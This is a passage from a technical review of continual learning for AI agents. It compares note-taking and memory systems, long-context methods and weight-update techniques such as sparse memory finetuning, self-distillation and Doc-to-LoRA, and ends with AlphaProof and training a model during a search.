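The final questions were new, so the gains on FORMULA are better evidence than the bank experiment that notes can help with unseen problems of a familiar type. Reading only a few lessons cut the cost by more than four fifths. It may also have lowered accuracy slightly, but the four-point gap amounts to only eight of 200 questions. On FINER, GraphMemory did not improve Haiku's performance. The team calls its results preliminary because it compared GraphMemory with only one other system and did not repeat the runs. GraphMemory also took about 1.8 times as long to answer each question because it has to search first.

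The team had to cap the full playbook at 80,000 tokens for Haiku, and accuracy levelled off or fell as the playbook approached that size.

### Reading a long record through code

An alternative to notes and summaries is to keep the full record. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) developed a way for a model to work on text far longer than its context window. The scaffold stores the text as a variable in a Python program and shows the model only the text's length and its beginning. The model then writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it into pieces and make a separate model call on each piece. The results also go into variables, so they don't fill the context window. The refund agent could use a separate call to read each of ten thousand old claims and record whether the parcel was late, then count the answers with ordinary code.

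The team tested GPT-5, which has a window of 272,000 tokens, and used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls on individual pieces.

| Test | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | Recursive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 questions, each needing several of 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0 (too long) | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| 50 questions that depend on nearly every line | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
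| 20 questions that depend on nearly every pair of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

In the last test, the text fits easily into GPT-5's window, but the model scored almost nothing until it could divide up the comparisons. Dividing them up about doubled the cost per question, from 16 cents to 33. Recursion matters less when the answer is in a few documents. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94 on the first test when it could read the documents from a file.

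Dividing up a problem also takes skill. On a separate set of long reasoning problems, the recursive method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 percent, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to divide the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0 and the overall score to 65.6. An agent could perhaps save hints like these in its notes.

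The model starts afresh with every question, so these experiments don't measure continual learning. They are still relevant because an agent with this ability could keep complete transcripts and decide later what to look for. The refund agent could check every old transcript for delivery dates, but only once it suspected that the dates mattered.

### Separating learning from starting ability

A strong model can get high scores throughout a series of tasks without learning anything from them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run every system both with its memory and with the memory wiped after each problem, and call the difference in scores the gain. To compare gains across different kinds of task, they divide by the room for improvement:

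normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The benchmark, led by researchers at Berkeley, has 301 problems in six series, including software repairs, sales forecasts and poker hands. The problems in each series share some structure that a model couldn't have learned in training.

One series consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The database has obscure column names, such as "vrf" for whether a purchase was verified, and lists prices in cents for one product group and in dollars for the others. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15 and a wrong answer scores 0, so a system that remembers the database can score higher by running fewer queries. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 22.1 out of 40 with its accumulated experience and 8.2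 without it, a normalised gain of (22.1 − 8.2) / (40 − 8.2), or about 44 percent.

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve systems and ran all but one of them five times on each series. The table below shows the average gain across all six series for seven of the systems.

| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
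| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves facts | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Keeping the whole history worked better than ACE and the notepads, but Mem0 matched it on the same model at the same cost. The team's conclusion that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems is therefore too broad. In late November 2026, the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed the same twelve systems, with slightly different figures that put Mem0 ahead on gain, at 22.4 percent to 18.9 percent.

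Newer models show a similar pattern. Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning*, ran the benchmark with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Keeping the whole history gave gains of 19, 30 and 23 percent respectively. Mem0 gave 10, 22 and 9 percent, and ACE gave 4, 9 and 4. The best result from any system, including the team's own, was 32 percent, so the fixed models still missed most of the improvement theoretically available.

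### When the rules change

Halfway through the database series, the database changes. For example, a new price column appears beside the old one, which stays in place with outdated prices. The lead researcher explained in a reading-group talk, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, 2026), that the system is told about the change and finds out when its answers are wrong. It then has to work out which things it learned are still true.

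Asawa and colleagues measure the gain on the first problem after such a change, when only old experience can help, separately from the gain on later problems, when the system has had some feedback. Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most from before a change but adapted more slowly afterwards. Claude Code and Sonnet with its whole history adapted faster. ACE had almost no gain on the first problem after a change.

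Poker is the most striking case of notes doing harm. The system plays 120 hands against opponents with fixed habits, such as one who calls every bet and another who folds too often, and the opponent changes four times. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard forced bet, used as a unit of profit) without any memory, but only about 115 with a notepad. One possible reason is that advice about one opponent can be badly wrong for the next. A player who stops bluffing because one opponent always calls will miss easy profits if the next one usually folds. Keeping the whole history raised winnings from 317 to 340, a gain small enough to be chance.

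### How written notes go wrong

A note can be correct for the case that produced it but too general to apply to others. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that correctly sorts some numbers from largest to smallest and writes down "put larger numbers first". The next request includes some of the same numbers but asks for them from smallest to largest. The agent retrieves the note and gets the order wrong. It then writes a second note for the new case, but the first note stays in the store and can cause the same mistake again.

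Their remedy, ReHarness, revises notes after the agent uses them. A model compares each note with the case it came from and the case where the agent just used it, then adds any missing condition, such as "only if descending". At the refund desk, this might limit "count from delivery" to return deadlines, excluding sales that end on a fixed date. Across three benchmarks and three models, ReHarness gained 24.0 percent on average, compared with 16.8 percent for the best alternative, which retrieved a few complete past cases. On Continual Learning Bench, however, with Claude and GPT it was only about two points ahead of keeping the whole history, and with Gemini the two were level.

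Agents can also give too much weight to the latest result. In the sales series, Asawa and colleagues describe an agent that decided its forecasts for a bed frame had been too high and cut them to about 228 a year for the next five years. One round later, it decided they had been too low and forecast sales rising from 321 to 580. A person would probably have tried something in between. The agent still had access to the earlier result but failed to use it.

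In another case, an agent had to estimate survival rates for 36 groups of patients from a series of medical studies that each measured different things. By the fifteenth study, it had decided that the definitions of 28 groups belonged to another project, and it gave all 28 the same survival figures, even though its notepad contained relevant results from earlier studies. Asawa suspects that models become too confident in their notes to revise them easily, which may be why an unedited history often works better, but he would need to look at specific failures to be sure.

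Some failures come from the software around the model. *SCLATE* (2026) compares ten combinations of scaffold and memory across ten models. It reports that the built-in memory of one scaffold, Hermes, rejects new facts once it is full. Every kind of memory tested did better than none, but adding a separate memory system to a scaffold that already kept notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. Most of these cases involved Hermes, whose own notes work well despite the size limit.

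### Whether the gains last

The longest series in Continual Learning Bench has 120 problems, and most have 40 or fewer. In the conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) accepted that these series may be too short to reveal the weaknesses of keeping everything in the context window.

Bajaj (2026), in *Measure Learning at Steady State*, gave two versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra, a longer series of 174 questions about a database of Formula 1 results. Each model answered the questions both in one continuous conversation and in a new conversation for each question. On the last 40 questions, Luna averaged 0.95 database queries per question in the continuous conversation and about 5.1 in new ones, while Terra averaged 1.08 and 3.85. Accuracy improved less consistently. Luna answered 74 of the 174 questions correctly in the continuous conversation, compared with 65 to 67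 in new ones, and Terra answered 87, compared with 63.

The continuous conversation also cost more, at $9.92 in total compared with about $4.50 for separate conversations. By the end, Luna was processing about 95,000 tokens of history with each question. Bajaj tried compaction at 25,000 tokens, which kept the history short but raised the total to $12.73. The summaries cost money, and each one interrupts the discount that providers give for recently processed text.

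Luna was already down to about one query by the second question. What it had learned about the database stayed useful for the rest of the series, but the results don't show that it kept getting better at the work. The database also never changed, so Luna had no outdated lessons to discard. The 174 questions might take an analyst a few weeks, whereas the refund agent is supposed to improve between January and June.

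Planned additions to Continual Learning Bench include longer series and systems that update their weights. The first version included no such systems, partly because Asawa thought few existing ones could learn well enough for realistic tasks. He expects another year or two of easy improvements from notes and context, but believes changing the weights will work better in the long run.

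## Experiments that write new experience into the weights

Asawa's prediction that weight updates will eventually work better than notes depends on overcoming catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights to answer many questions, so correcting one answer can change others.

### Why new training damages old answers

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results. With weights (1, 0), it answers the input (1, 1) with 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, which is correct. It then has to learn to answer the input (1, 0) with 3. The second input is 0, so the second weight doesn't affect this answer, and gradient descent changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3. The network now answers (1, 0) correctly, but it answers (1, 1) with 3 instead of 1.

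The network could have gotten both answers right with weights of (3, −2), which give 3 for the new input and 3 − 2 = 1 for the old one. Training on the new example alone can't find these weights, because the second weight doesn't affect the output for that example. Rehearsal, also called replay, finds them by training on the old example again. In the table below, each step fully corrects one example with the smallest possible change to the weights.

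| Step | Weights | Old answer (should be 1) | New answer (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Train on the new example | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Rehearse the old one | (2, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| Train on the new example | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| Rehearse the old one | (2.5, −1.5) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Train on the new example | (3, −1.5) | 1.5 | 3 |

Each round halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (3, −2).

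A language model has billions of weights and a vast number of old answers to protect. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that the material to rehearse grows as the model learns, and that a modern model has already been through several rounds of training, all of which need protecting. Keeping old data for rehearsal also raises privacy concerns, as Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues note in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026). The retailer with the refund agent probably doesn't even have the data that its provider used to train the model.

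### Twenty facts, one at a time

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ordinary training copes with a series of small updates. The team, at the AI company Baseten, invented facts that mostly contradict what a model has already learned, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The main model was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. The team trained a new LoRA adapter on each of twenty facts in turn, merging it permanently into the weights before starting on the next fact.

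The experiment compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other had 24 varied examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with the usual belief.

The questions test whether a model can use a fact as well as recite it. One asks whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A model that replies only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C gets credit under lenient marking, but strict marking requires it to conclude that the container would melt. Right after training on repeated statements, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 or 4 points. The pattern also held in a model with 8 billion weights, and when the team trained all of the smaller model's weights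 instead of using an adapter.

Training on the repeated statement for eight times as long didn't consistently improve the model's performance on questions that required it to use the fact. Varied examples helped, even without worked consequences. In one comparison, 24 different restatements and simple questions cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4.

This supports Branwen's suggestion of training on paraphrases and questions. It also suggests that the retailer could have a model reword the rule about late parcels automatically, without foreseeing every case in which it might matter. But the test questions all mention Zorvathine, so this experiment doesn't test whether a model would apply the rule for returns to a warranty claim when the customer doesn't mention the rule.

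### What later updates do to earlier facts

After training the models on the twentieth fact, O'Neill and colleagues tested them on the first nineteen. Under strict marking, the model trained on repeated statements answered 1 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 46 percent for the model trained on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the results were about 3 and 37 percent.

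The team then checked whether a fact survives because of its own training or because of the training that follows. They trained the model on one fact and then on ten others, trying every combination of the two kinds of data.

| | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model retained the first fact depended on how the team taught the other ten, not on how well they had taught the first. One possible reason is that training on a single repeated sentence moves the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger changes do more damage. The team didn't control for the size of the change.

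Models trained on repeated statements may still have stored many of the earlier facts they could no longer recall, although O'Neill and colleagues call their evidence for this indirect. In 54 cases, a model failed every question about an earlier fact, but the original statement typically kept 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained from training. In about two thirds of its wrong answers, the model gave content from a later fact.

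The updates also reduced the model's general ability. On 100 unrelated questions, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, its score fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent after twenty updates with varied examples, the better of the two kinds of data. That is too large a loss for twenty sentences of new information. The team also penalised overlap between the adapters to keep them from interfering with one another. This reduced the overlap, but the model remembered about as much as before.

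### Changing only a few memory slots

If models forget because many answers share the same weights, changing very few weights in each update might reduce forgetting. Lin and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley tested this on a model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced one of its ordinary layers with a memory layer of a million slots, each holding a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. For every token, the layer finds the few dozen keys that best match what the model is processing and mixes their values into its output. This resembles a search through embeddings, except that the slots are part of the network and training can change them.

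When new text arrives, training changes only the slots that this text uses unusually often. Each slot i gets a score:

score(i) = (c(i) / C) × log((B + 1) / (b(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is how often the model uses slot i on the new text, and C is the total for all slots. B is the number of batches of general text the team ran through the model beforehand, and b(i) is the number of those batches in which the model used the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1 percent of the use on the new text, and B is 1,000. The model used the first slot in all 1,000 general batches, perhaps because it helps with grammar, so its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/1,001) = 0. It used the second in only nine, so that slot's score is 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046, and training would change only the second slot.

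The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, changing at most 500 slots at each step. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89 percent after full fine-tuning, 71 percent with a LoRA adapter, and only 11 percent with sparse updates. With sparse updates, the model retained the new facts at least as well as with the other methods. A single fact seems to need very little space, since changing 25 slots was enough for the model to answer some of the questions.

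These results look far better than those of O'Neill and colleagues, even after fifty times as many updates. But Lin and colleagues tested whether the model could recall its new facts, which is easier than drawing conclusions from them.

Most existing models have no memory layers. Goyal and colleagues replaced three layers of a half-billion-weight Qwen model with memory layers. This damaged the model, so they retrained the new parts on general conversations. The model then forgot less when learning new facts than it did under full fine-tuning. The best rule for choosing slots differed between the two sets of facts they tried. Their model was smaller than the one at Meta, so the trial doesn't show whether the method works in a model of commercial size.

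### Letting the model choose which layers to change

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, leave the choice of weights to the model itself. When Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion weights, reads a new passage, it writes a list of up to ten of its 28 layers. The software then trains adapters in those layers only. To teach the model to choose well, the team had it propose ten lists for each practice passage and tried them all, scoring each one by

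reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

Setting λ to 0 rewards learning without penalizing forgetting. After this preparation, the model worked through 100 Wikipedia passages in sequence and answered questions about them without seeing the text.

| Method | Accuracy right after each passage | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No training, question only | 28.2% | 28.2% |
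| Ordinary training, one passage at a time | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Model chooses layers, λ = 0 | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Model chooses layers, λ = 1 | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

Penalising forgetting clearly helped, whereas ordinary training almost destroyed the model's ability to answer. But after training on all 100 passages, even the best method scored only 20.5 percent on questions about them, below the 28.2 percent the model scored before this training. Always training the last ten layers preserved almost as much as letting the model select which layers to train, so the selection mainly improved what the model learned at first.

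### A model that teaches itself

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate text that someone else wrote, which can pull its weights a long way from where they were. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the model's own answers instead. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and a worked example, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and at each token, training shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In its basic form, the quantity to minimise is

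L(θ) = E[log π(y | x; θ) − log π(y | x, c)]

where x is the question, c is the worked example, y is the student's answer and θ stands for the student's weights. E means the average over answers that the student might write. The first term is the log-probability that the student gives to its answer, and the second is the log-probability that the teacher gives to the same answer.

Suppose the refund agent, as the student, has written "thirty days from" and gives "purchase" a probability of 0.8 as the next word. The teacher, which has read a supervisor's correction, gives it 0.1. If the student writes "purchase", that word adds log 0.8 − log 0.1, or about 2.1, to the quantity. Where the student's and teacher's probabilities agree, there is almost nothing to correct, so training mostly leaves the model's other behavior unchanged. The team found that a closely related formula worked better in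 practice.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on three skills in sequence: answering chemistry questions, choosing the right software tool and reasoning about medical cases. With their method, the model kept each skill while it learned the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill faded as soon as training moved on. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found a similar advantage in programming, where a model that learned from its own attempts forgot less than one that imitated a fixed set of answers from a teacher model.

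Self-distillation works only if the model can make good use of the worked example. On the chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, one with 7 billion did four points better, and one with 14 billion did seven points better. Self-distillation needs about two and a half times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. As a side effect, the student sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text" when it had no text, because it had learned to imitate a teacher that had one.

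O'Neill and colleagues got less encouraging results with related methods. In their series of twenty facts, learning from the student's own answers left accuracy on earlier facts at 27 to 31 percent, compared with 13 percent for imitating fixed teacher answers and 46 percent for training directly on varied examples. They updated the model after every fact, which is closer to learning on the job than Shenfeld and colleagues' method of training on a whole dataset before moving to the next.

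The method can also harm models that reason at length before answering. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five such models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, using a teacher that saw full solutions to mathematics problems. All five models then did worse on competition mathematics, by between 0.8 and 6.4 percentage points on average, and the drop was largest when they were allowed to reason at length. A teacher that can see the solution has little need for words like "wait" and "maybe", so training discouraged the student from using them, even though the student had no solution to work from and such words often come just before a model reconsiders a mistake.

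Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage. In one comparison, a model with 1.7 billion weights that learned from a larger teacher got worse with the hints but improved from 37.2 to 39.2 percent without them.

Shenfeld and colleagues had found the opposite with the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think, whose accuracy on medical questions rose from 31.2 to 43.7 percent. Perhaps those questions require less backtracking than competition mathematics. The Olmo model in the mathematics study also lost the least accuracy of the five models. A developer would still have to check for damage to reasoning after each update, even if the model had learned the new material well.

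### An adapter from a single reading

The methods described so far all need some training each time the model learns something. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) do the training in advance. They built a second network, with 309 million weights, that turns a document into a LoRA adapter for the main model in one pass. They trained this network on a very large collection of documents with questions about them, until the main model gave similar answers with the adapter alone and with the document in its context window.

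The main model, from Google's Gemma 2 series, has about 2 billion weights. On a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, its score with the adapter was 82.5 percent of its score with the passage in the prompt. Producing the adapter took less than a second, while training one for each passage in the usual way took more than 100 seconds and gave worse results. With far more time, the usual way would probably produce the better adapter.

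In a simpler test, the model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in a long document. It did so almost perfectly for documents of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the length of its context window, even though the second network had been trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. The adapter also saves memory, needing less than 50 megabytes extra per answer for a 128,000-token document, compared with more than 12 gigabytes when the model reads the document directly.

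Detaching an adapter restores the original model exactly, so an adapter can't permanently damage old abilities. But these experiments give the model one document at a time. If the refund agent made an adapter from each day's transcripts, it would have hundreds by the end of the year. It would need to either combine them without interference or search for the right one for each customer, and searching would give it the same retrieval problem as an agent with notes.

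### Networks that change while they read

Some researchers build weight updates into the network's normal operation. *Titans* (2025), from Google, describes a model that contains a smaller network, called a memory module, whose weights change as the model processes text. The more a piece of text differs from the module's predictions, the more strongly the module stores it. Models with this design can handle more than 2 million tokens. As with test-time training on a single hard problem, it is difficult to separate adapting to an input from learning from it.

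Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the design on a small scale because Google had not released its code. The memory module helped when the model had to read its input in short chunks. In a test of film recommendations, it raised a standard ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, about level with an established system. The team then froze the rest of the model and trained only the memory on news articles. After 50 passes through the text, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly made it worse. The team suspects that the frozen parts couldn't work with a memory that kept changing. The original may do better than this small version, but the result suggests that adding a changeable part to a fixed model isn't enough to make it learn.

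*Nested Learning* (2025) introduces Hope, a design in which blocks of weights change at different speeds. For example, one block might change every 500 tokens and another every 8,000, while a third hardly ever changes. If a fast block overwrites something useful, a slower one may still contain it. The researchers adapted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights for a set of classification tests, and they trained other models of up to 1.3 billion weights from scratch.

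Their most interesting test involves Manchu, a nearly extinct language of north-eastern China, and Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with very few speakers. A model studies material on the two languages and then translates phrases into English. When an ordinary model studied one language at a time, it learned a useful amount from its context window. When it studied both in sequence, its scores dropped almost to their level without any study. Hope kept more of both languages, and each additional level, which updates at its own speed, helped. With three additional levels, its scores after studying both languages were close to the ordinary model's after studying only one.

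It is less clear how long such learning lasts. *Nested Learning* classes the kind of updating used in Titans as in-context learning, because what the module has learned is lost when the context ends. Hope's slower blocks might retain some Kalamang for a week, but the translation test doesn't measure this because it comes straight after the study material. A refund agent with a memory module like the one in Titans might handle a very long day well but have to start learning again the next morning.

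### Comparison with a fixed model that has the text

Small models can clearly absorb new facts and skills into their weights, and the better methods prevent much of the forgetting. Finding out whether the weights have to change also requires testing a fixed model with the same information in its context window, which some of these teams did.

| Experiment | Size of model | New material | Trained model without the text | Fixed model with the text |
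|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 4 billion | Invented facts, after twenty updates | 46% | 83% |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 7 billion | Articles about disasters in 2025 | 89% | 91% |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 billion | Documents of 16,000–32,000 tokens | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 billion | Documents of 32,000–64,000 tokens | 37.0% | 35.5% |

The first comparison is the most lopsided. Both figures come from questions that require the model to use a fact, but the fixed model was tested on different invented facts of the same kind. All twenty facts would fit in a notes file of a few hundred tokens, so nobody would have a practical reason to train on them.

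The Wikipedia articles about disasters added up to about 200,000 tokens, too many for the model's context window. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore gave the fixed model the correct article for each question, as if a search had found it. A real search would sometimes fail, so in practice the trained model might compare more favorably with the fixed one. The trained model's accuracy depended heavily on the training method. It was 9 percent after training on the articles themselves, 80 percent after training on questions and answers about them, and 89 percent after self-distillation.

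Wang and colleagues found that changing the weights gave a small advantage, but they tested only 40 shorter documents and 20 longer ones. Giving the fixed model a summary instead of the full text narrowed the difference to 3 points on the shorter documents and 1 point on the longer ones. A fixed model that was better at reading long documents might have done as well as the trained one.

The translation test has a similar limitation. The ordinary model had trouble only when it studied both languages. A scaffold could have kept the material on Manchu and Kalamang in separate files and loaded only the file it needed, which would have recreated the easier condition of studying one language. Hope's best result was close to the ordinary model's score in that condition.

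Self-distillation in particular can't easily show that a fixed model is inadequate. The teacher starts out as the original model with the text in view, so the student begins by learning to do without the text what the model could already do with it. Over time the student might go further. In the version that Shenfeld and colleagues mostly used, the teacher's weights gradually follow the student's, so a model that had absorbed the idea of a matrix could become a better teacher of eigenvectors. Byrnes's argument is about this kind of progress, in which each new concept makes the next one possible, but none of these experiments includes such a chain of concepts.

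Most of these experiments test facts from written documents, where a fixed model is at its strongest. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is the natural solution for such tasks today. They are more interested in agents that get better at programming with experience, where it is hard to say what an agent should retrieve. The three skills that Shenfeld and colleagues taught their model are closer to this kind of learning, but they compared self-distillation with other ways of training, not with a fixed model that could look up similar worked examples. A more direct test would give two copies of a model the same series of jobs and the same computing budget. One copy would train on its experience, and the other would keep the best notes it could. If only the trained copy improved on new jobs, that would be evidence that notes are not enough.

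Efficiency may be a better reason to change the weights. An agent that answers thousands of questions about the same material must process it repeatedly if it is in the context window, while an adapter stores it in a small fraction of the memory. This supports the weakest reading of "necessary", in which a fixed model can do the work but loses to a competitor that is cheaper to run.

The largest model in these experiments has 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The self-distillation results suggest that larger models gain more from this method, because they are better at learning from the worked example in the teacher's context window. But the same ability would help a larger fixed model learn from its notes, so the advantage of changing the weights over using notes may not grow with model size.

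## Experiments on transfer between related problems

Byrnes, Patel and Lee expect weight changes to give a system intuition and the ability to transfer what it learns to new problems. Recalling facts about an invented metal requires very little of either. Hard problems in mathematics and engineering are better tests because a system has to find out for itself what works. A series of related tasks can also show whether experience with one helps with the next.

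### A feel for an olympiad problem

In Second Thoughts' *What It’s Like To Solve a Math Olympiad Problem*, Steve Newman describes solving problem 3 from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, taking notes as he worked. Newman is an entrepreneur who competed in the Olympiad for the United States in 1983 and 1984. The problem starts with a few arbitrary whole numbers, and each later number in the sequence counts how many times the number before it has appeared so far. Contestants had to prove that if the numbers in odd positions form one list and those in even positions form another, at least one of the lists eventually repeats in a loop.

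Newman started with a single 1, which gives 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1 and so on, with a 1 in every second place. He guessed that 1 would always become the most common number but couldn't prove it. When he started with 1, 2, 2 instead, 2 appeared as often as 1, so the guess was wrong. After trying more examples, he proved that the sequence eventually alternates between small and large numbers. He then spent some time looking for a measure of disorder that always falls, but gave up.

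Newman succeeded by using the standard principle that a process must eventually repeat itself if it has a limited number of possible states and each state determines the next. He applied this to the differences between how often the various small numbers had appeared. He thinks he took at least two or three times as long as contestants are allowed.

Lee (2024), in *LLMs are much worse than humans at learning from experience*, interprets this as two processes running at once. Newman was using strategies he already had, as a language model does when it answers a question, and also developing an intuition for this particular problem, which helped him choose his next steps. Lee compares the second process to training.

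Newman puts more emphasis on strategies and on a large stock of known techniques. Most of what he learned along the way ended up on his notepad as examples, names for ideas and small proved results, all of which a fixed model could keep in its context window. He did have something like a hunch, a "fuzzy sense" that some numbers needed to catch up with others before the loop could begin, well before he could prove anything about it. The final proof depends on a precise version of that idea, but he could put even the fuzzy version into words.

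It is also unclear from the account whether lasting changes in his brain were necessary over those few hours. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, connections between neurons change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime, so people have no sharp boundary between working on a problem and learning from it.

### AlphaProof's practice problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof attempted the same olympiad. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a network with 3 billion weights that proposes the next step of a proof and estimates how many steps remain. A search program explores the proposals, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, rejects any step that doesn't work. If a long search failed, AlphaProof trained on the problem itself:

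1. Gemini wrote variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. Promising variants served as starting points for more, over as many as 15 rounds, which produced hundreds of thousands.
2. A copy of the network tried to prove or disprove the variants and the original problem.
3. Lean checked each attempt, and training adjusted the network's weights to make the successful steps more likely.
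4. The cycle continued until the network proved the original problem or ran out of computing time.

Gemini might write a variant like Newman's case of a sequence that starts with a single 1. The table shows the share of problems that AlphaProof solved with and without this extra training. Computing time is the average per problem on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

| Method | Computing time | Past olympiad problems | University contest problems |
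|---|---|---|---|
| Search with fixed weights | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search with fixed weights | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues say that training on variants often solves problems that more searching would not. The table can't confirm this, because the trained versions used between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing as the longest search. As search time increased from 2 minutes to 12 hours, the fixed version gained about 4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, a 500-day search would solve about 56 percent of the olympiad problems and 53 percent of the university ones, only slightly below the results with training. Longer searches usually bring diminishing returns, so the advantage of training may be larger than this estimate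 suggests, but these figures can't establish its size.

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, each after two or three days of training on variants. One of them was problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on Newman's problem 3, which belongs to combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Even with training on variants, it solved only 20 percent of past olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 76 percent in number theory and 73 percent in algebra. One of Newman's readers suggested that problem 3 requires seeing the sequence in a new form, as Newman did when he drew a grid of counts. The same reader also offered a more mundane explanation, that combinatorics may be clumsy to write in Lean.

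These scores are now mainly of historical interest. After a later olympiad, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argued that it was too early to say general language models had caught up with AlphaProof. AI systems have since become far better at mathematics than either AlphaProof or the language models of that time.

AlphaProof is still one of the clearest examples of transfer between related problems through weight changes, because what the network learned from a variant was useful only if it helped with the original. In the benchmark tests, the network trained on variants of many target problems at once, so some of what it learned for one target may also have helped with others. Hubert and colleagues don't report how well a network specialised in this way does on problems outside its training set. They also point out that contest problems draw on a fixed set of mathematical concepts,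 whereas research mathematics keeps adding new ones.

### Training a model during a search

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, uses language models with fixed weights to search for better solutions to mathematical and engineering problems. It stores past attempts and their scores, then builds new prompts from the promising ones. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) also stored past attempts, but they trained the model on them during the search. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and updated a LoRA adapter 50 times, once after every 512 attempts. A full run therefore took 25,600 attempts and cost about $500.

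Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a high average score, but a search needs only one excellent solution. The team therefore had the model maximise

J = log(average of e^(βR))

where R is the score of an attempt and β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to

e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR)) − 1

Suppose three attempts score 0, 1 and 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning subtracts their average from each score, which gives −1, 0 and +1, so it neither encourages nor discourages the middle attempt. With β = 2, the formula gives about −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training discourages the middle attempt too. This suits a search for a record-breaking result, but it would be a poor way to train a refund agent, which needs to be reliable.

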